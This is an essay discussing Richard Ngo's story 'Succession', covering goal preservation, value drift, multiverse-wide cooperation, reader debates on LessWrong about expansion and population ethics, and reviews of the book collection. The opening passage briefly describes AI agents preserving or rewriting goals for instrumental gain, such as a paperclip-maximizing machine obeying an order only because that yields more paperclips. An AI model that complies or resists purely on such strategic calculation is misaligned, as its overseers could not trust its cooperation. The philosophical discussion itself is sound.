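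This is one of the few situations in which an agent would not preserve its goals. Omohundro describes an exception, suggested by Carl Shulman, in which an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal it to its opponent to make its threats believable. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives a starker example, in which someone orders a machine that cares only about paperclips to care about ecosystems instead. The machine calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing, so it rewrites its goal.

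A single change like this isn't value drift, if drift means unintended change, because both sides choose it and spend centuries predicting its effects. A long series is harder to judge. Suppose the posthumans abhor some alien custom, and a first revision leaves them merely indifferent to it. Judging by their new values, they could then accept a second revision that introduces the custom among them, although the original posthumans would never have agreed to it. They would have chosen each revision and still ended up with a result they originally didn't want. An agent that met the condition set by Everitt and colleagues would foresee the second revision and treat it as a reason against the first.

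The home civilizations also have to confirm each revision, which should catch some bad bargains. But the posthumans who vote on the treaty live about a billion years after their civilization's first probes set out, and their values may have changed by then. In the meantime, whatever V4 agreed to applies in the galaxies near the border.

### Bargaining with other universes

In some of the later revisions, the probe and the aliens adjust their agreement to fit the deals they expect to make with civilizations in other universes. They hope to join those civilizations in a "multiverse-wide cooperative", a phrase that resembles the title of a paper on the subject.

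*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone gets $5 if all defect and $38 if all cooperate. Hofstadter's argument, known as superrationality, is that players who know they think alike should expect to make the same choice, and should therefore cooperate.

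Oesterheld extends the idea to a universe, or many universes, so large that it contains other minds that reason as we do but want different things. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and you can either do 1 unit of good by your own standards or 100 units by the standards of strangers you will never meet. If you choose the 100, that is evidence that people who think like you elsewhere will do the same for your values. To get the most out of this, everyone should pursue the same compromise:

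u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Each u stands for one participant's goals, and each λ is the weight given to those goals. If the posthumans and the aliens are aiming for something similar, it makes sense that they keep revising their treaty, because each civilization they add to their map could shift the compromise.

Oesterheld distinguishes this from the usual acausal trade, in which the parties need models of each other and can get stuck in an endless loop, with A trying to predict B, who is trying to predict A. The story is closer to this version, since the two sides are mapping every possible civilization. Such a map would help with a central problem in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies how to choose a compromise when nobody is sure what the others want or what situation they are in.

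The main objection is that evidence about what others will do gives you no influence over them. On this view, a civilization in another universe will act the same way whatever you do, so making sacrifices for it is a waste. Oesterheld concedes that no experiment could settle the dispute. If you cooperate with an exact copy of yourself and both of you win, a critic can always reply that your copy would have cooperated anyway, so you would have won more by defecting. When Hofstadter tried a version of this game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected. The posthumans are changing their values for partners who can never confirm that they are doing the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of this research took place, doesn't currently treat it as a priority, according to its *Overview*.

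### The old mind's place

The narrator has no part in most of this work. It is still famous, but nobody needs it any more.

The probe's last upgrade makes it better company but leaves its desire for growth unchanged. Hanson expects colonists who fall behind the frontier to take almost any gamble to catch up. The probe is now hundreds of millions of years behind and as restless as ever, but it stays where it is and colonizes simulated galaxies instead.

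## How did readers respond, and is this future worth wanting?

"Succession" did well on LessWrong for a story, though Ngo had a much bigger success earlier that year. GreaterWrong (2023), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists it with 159 points from reader votes and 48 comments. Only one other of the 50 or so posts on that page, which covers 20 to 25 December 2023, scored as high. Ngo's story "∀", posted three days before "Succession", got 37 points and one comment, according to GreaterWrong. *The ants and the grasshopper* (Ngo, 2023), from that June, got 496 points and is fifth in GreaterWrong's ranking of the year's posts. It has about three times as many points as "Succession" but slightly fewer comments, at 45.

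LessWrong's *Curated & Popular* podcast (2022) narrates every post with at least 125 points, so "Succession" qualified for an audio version. The story drew less attention in LessWrong's annual review, in which members revisit posts from an earlier year and pick out those that have lasted. Its listing from June 2025, after the review of 2023's posts, shows no reviews, while "The ants and the grasshopper" has four.

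Many of the comments on "Succession" are about braking, dust and fuel, but the longest exchange was about whether anyone should want this future.

### Expansion for its own sake?

The exchange began with a reader who thought the story should have been called something like "Two Clippies Collide". Clippy is forum slang for the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI, made famous by Bostrom, that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. The reader, who would rather look at stars that nobody had mined, complained that the probe and the aliens negotiate at enormous length and then keep expanding purely for the sake of it.

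The comparison is unfair in one way because, as another reader pointed out, the probes are a means to an end: the posthumans want to fill their territory with beings who have very good lives. But Ngo spends nearly the whole story on the means. He covers the colonists' arrival in a couple of sentences and doesn't describe how they live. The only leisure he describes in any detail is the narrator's, which consists of simulated colonization. Readers can easily come away thinking that everyone in this civilization lives to expand.

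One reader compared settling the universe to building cities in a vast empty desert. They loved nature and didn't want to pave over the Earth's wilderness, but thought that people were a large part of the best the world has to offer, and that if we kept 99.9% of the universe as a nature reserve, almost nobody would be around to see it. The critic answered that the usual plan is much more extreme: take apart as many solar systems as possible, turn them into computers, and run as many minds as the energy allows. The first reader called this a caricature, like saying that a capitalist society plans to cover every inch of land with tower blocks.

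Ngo's text gives both of them some support. The narrator expects its probes to reach every star in the galaxy, and the two civilizations later bring the stars together to build their computer, so little wilderness will survive there. Ngo also never mentions the narrator checking a planet for life before taking it apart.

On the other hand, the planned population is surprisingly small. The posthumans are building for "trillions of trillions" of minds. Suppose that means 10²⁴ minds, spread over the roughly 200,000 bright galaxies within 500 million light-years of home, with 100 billion stars in each. That makes about 50 million minds per star. If the star were Sun-like, each mind would have nearly 400,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. Ngo probably didn't mean the phrase as a careful estimate, and the minds may be enormous, but a civilization that only wanted to maximize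 the number of minds could plan for far more.

### If you don't take it, who will?

The critic said they understood what other members were calling for but didn't like it. They thought it was fine to be finite, to die, and not to maximize anything. Another reader thought this was a brave thing to say on LessWrong, where members had voted to disagree with it. But this reader objected that if you leave a galaxy alone, someone else will probably take it and may use it for something you hate.

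The critic replied that people were already planning to take everything and use it for something distasteful. A civilization could instead take just enough to shut down anyone who tried to grab the rest. That might explain why nobody has seen aliens, if "tasteful aliens" have set traps for civilizations that expand too much.

Nobody in the thread answered this proposal, which was made jokingly but deserves more attention. It is more ambitious than it sounds, because probes travelling at 0.9999c arrive soon after the first sign of them, so the guards would need to be in place beforehand in every galaxy they were protecting. Whoever sent them would have to get there first, just as the posthumans had to. But once there, the guards could leave most of the stars alone. If Hanson is right that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself against later arrivals, a few fortified solar systems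 per galaxy might be enough. The threat of rivals is therefore a good reason to arrive early, but it doesn't justify using up everything on arrival.

In "Succession", the rival aliens also turn out to be good neighbours. If the posthumans had left the galaxy alone, the aliens would have filled it with lives that were very good by alien standards. That would have been a loss for the posthumans, but a much smaller one than losing the galaxy to a paperclip maximizer. The posthumans couldn't have known this when they launched their probes.

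### Does anyone need to create these minds?

The critic also argued that, beyond a certain point, creating more minds would add no interestingly new experiences, and that nobody has to consider the preferences of beings who don't exist.

A reader answered that people still find meaning in falling in love and starting a family, though billions have done so before, and in ordinary careers and visiting places that millions of tourists have already seen. This is a good reply to the argument about novelty, because someone's marriage isn't worth less to them when their neighbours are married too. The critic judged the extra lives as a spectator, while the reader considered what it would be like to live them.

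But as the critic said, it doesn't answer the other argument, because a person who doesn't exist has no point of view from which life could feel meaningful. A later comment by jbash developed the point, arguing that you have to care about the experiences of a mind you create, but a mind you don't create will never have any, so you needn't ask whether it would have found its life meaningful.

This raises one of the main questions in population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with comparing futures that have different people in them. Does the fact that someone would have a good life give us a reason to create them? On the total view, it does, because each good life adds to the world's total wellbeing. On a person-affecting view, a future can be better only if it is better for somebody, and nobody loses anything by never existing. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who defended a view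 of this kind, wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

The critic's position has a well-known difficulty. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a mind that would only suffer. If its future misery is a reason not to create it, why isn't a happy mind's future happiness a reason to create that one? Saying that only real experiences matter doesn't help, because neither mind exists when we have to choose.

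The total view also has a problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. It favours a huge population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one with wonderful lives, as long as the huge one is large enough. Ngo's posthumans avoid the worst version because they want every life to be extremely good, but they still need a reason to think that more such lives are better.

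The reader who had written about love made another argument. Would-be parents often care about the children they might have, and those children may go on to care about a next generation. Some minds, the reader added, will also want to explore a new galaxy or enjoy the status of settling it first. This argument is better because it doesn't require possible people to have any claim on us. Posthumans who want descendants have a reason to create them, just as parents do. But the argument rests on what existing people want, and the critic is an existing person who wants the stars left alone.

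A final reply was that it would be unfair if one person's limited vision kept immeasurable wonders from ever existing. This assumes that their absence would be a loss, which the critic denied.

The critic also mentioned in passing that the plan assumes these minds would have experiences. Elsewhere in the comments, one reader objected to Ngo's phrase "virtual minds", because a mind is a mind whatever it runs on. Another suspected that producing human experience efficiently would take specialized hardware, perhaps built for each individual. The narrator never considers that a mind might work perfectly well and feel nothing. If the colonists were like that, the posthumans would have used up the stars and created nothing of value, even on the total view.

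### The ants and the grasshopper

One reader told the critic that "Succession" gives only part of the picture, and recommended "The ants and the grasshopper" as a companion that shows what all the resources are for. It is a set of variations on Aesop's fable about a grasshopper who sings all summer and begs the ants for food in winter. In one version, the ants refuse because helping would create bad incentives. In another, they help, and their bureaucracy grows so large that they stop producing food. In a third, the hungry grasshoppers turn into locusts and destroy the colony.

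The later versions take place in space. The ants are a civilization that does nothing but race to conquer galaxies, and the grasshopper is the last of the humans who spent their resources on "laughter and love". When the grasshopper asks for help, the ants admit they don't know what they will do with the galaxies once the race is over.

In the last version, the grasshopper gives the ants its energy reserves and lets them search its mind for shortcuts that could improve their next probes. In return, they store a compressed copy of it. When expansion reaches its physical limits, they will run the copy again and finally begin to create the societies that all the effort was for.

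The ending of *The ants and the grasshopper* gives the expansion a purpose, but it is vague about what these societies will be like, and they won't exist until the race is over. "Succession" is more reassuring, because colonists move into the settled galaxies and the posthumans know from the start what they want to do there. The ants who have no idea why they are expanding are much more like the critic's Clippies than Ngo's probe is.

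The story works better as a warning about being content to stay small. The grasshopper's people made that choice, and the survivor has to accept whatever terms the ants offer. This suggests a problem with settling the readers' dispute through a deal like the one in "Succession", where each civilization gives up what the other most abhors. The posthumans could leave a tenth of their galaxies unmined and still create most of the lives they want. But the aliens in "Succession" get a fair hearing because they have a fleet of probes and a civilization to match the posthumans' own. People who had stayed at home to watch the stars would have to rely on the posthumans' goodwill.

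### The book

Encour Press published the collection, *The Gentle Romance* (Ngo, 2025), on 12 December 2025. It has 224 pages and includes three new stories. Ngo hasn't said which of the older stories he revised, or how much, so it isn't clear whether "Succession" changed.

The fullest praise for "Succession" comes from *The Gentle Romance Book Review*, whose reviewer received a free early copy and gave the book four out of five. They enjoyed "Succession" and "Tinker", a story about an AI that designs computer chips, because the engineering is realistic and the numbers "add up correctly". That praise is too generous to "Succession", given how much fuel its engines need and its implausible number of target galaxies. The reviewer's complaints are about other stories, such as "From The Archives", which they found slow and confusing.

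The same reviewer treats it as obvious that "we will spread out in all directions at the speed of light", and thinks the motivations in both stories are exactly what you would expect in the real world. The critic on LessWrong sees those motivations as the problem.

On Goodreads, 15 of the book's first 24 ratings were five stars. Four of the eight reviewers there had received free copies. The only review that mentions "Succession" is a copy of the one just quoted. Another reader found the book realistic but "very optimistic" about AI.

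Barker, in a review also called *The Gentle Romance*, gave up about three-quarters of the way through the book. He had trusted a glowing recommendation from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, but felt he understood perhaps one story, about a worker who abuses his AI agents. He complained that Ngo tells readers as little as possible and leaves them to work out the rest. Barker doesn't mention "Succession", and his complaint hardly fits it, since its narrator explains almost every decision.

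In his *Book Announcement*, Ngo said the stories share the theme of struggling to hold on to our identities as technology radically changes our lives. "Succession" is an odd fit, because its narrator accepts each new mind without a struggle.

Ngo discussed the future beyond humanity more directly in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Faggella, which the podcast directory podm8 dates to 25 April 2025. The interview is part of a series called "Worthy Successor", about what kinds of posthuman intelligence would deserve to steer the future. Its title, *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures* (Faggella), suggests a range of good outcomes.

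*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts Faggella's idea with a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what we care about, even if nothing in it was morally offensive. "Succession" falls somewhere between the two. Its posthumans descend from us and still have their own values to bargain with, but they are willing to change those values and perhaps to merge with another species. The critic on LessWrong had a different worry, and would presumably have disliked a universe full of ordinary humans just as much if every star were put to use.
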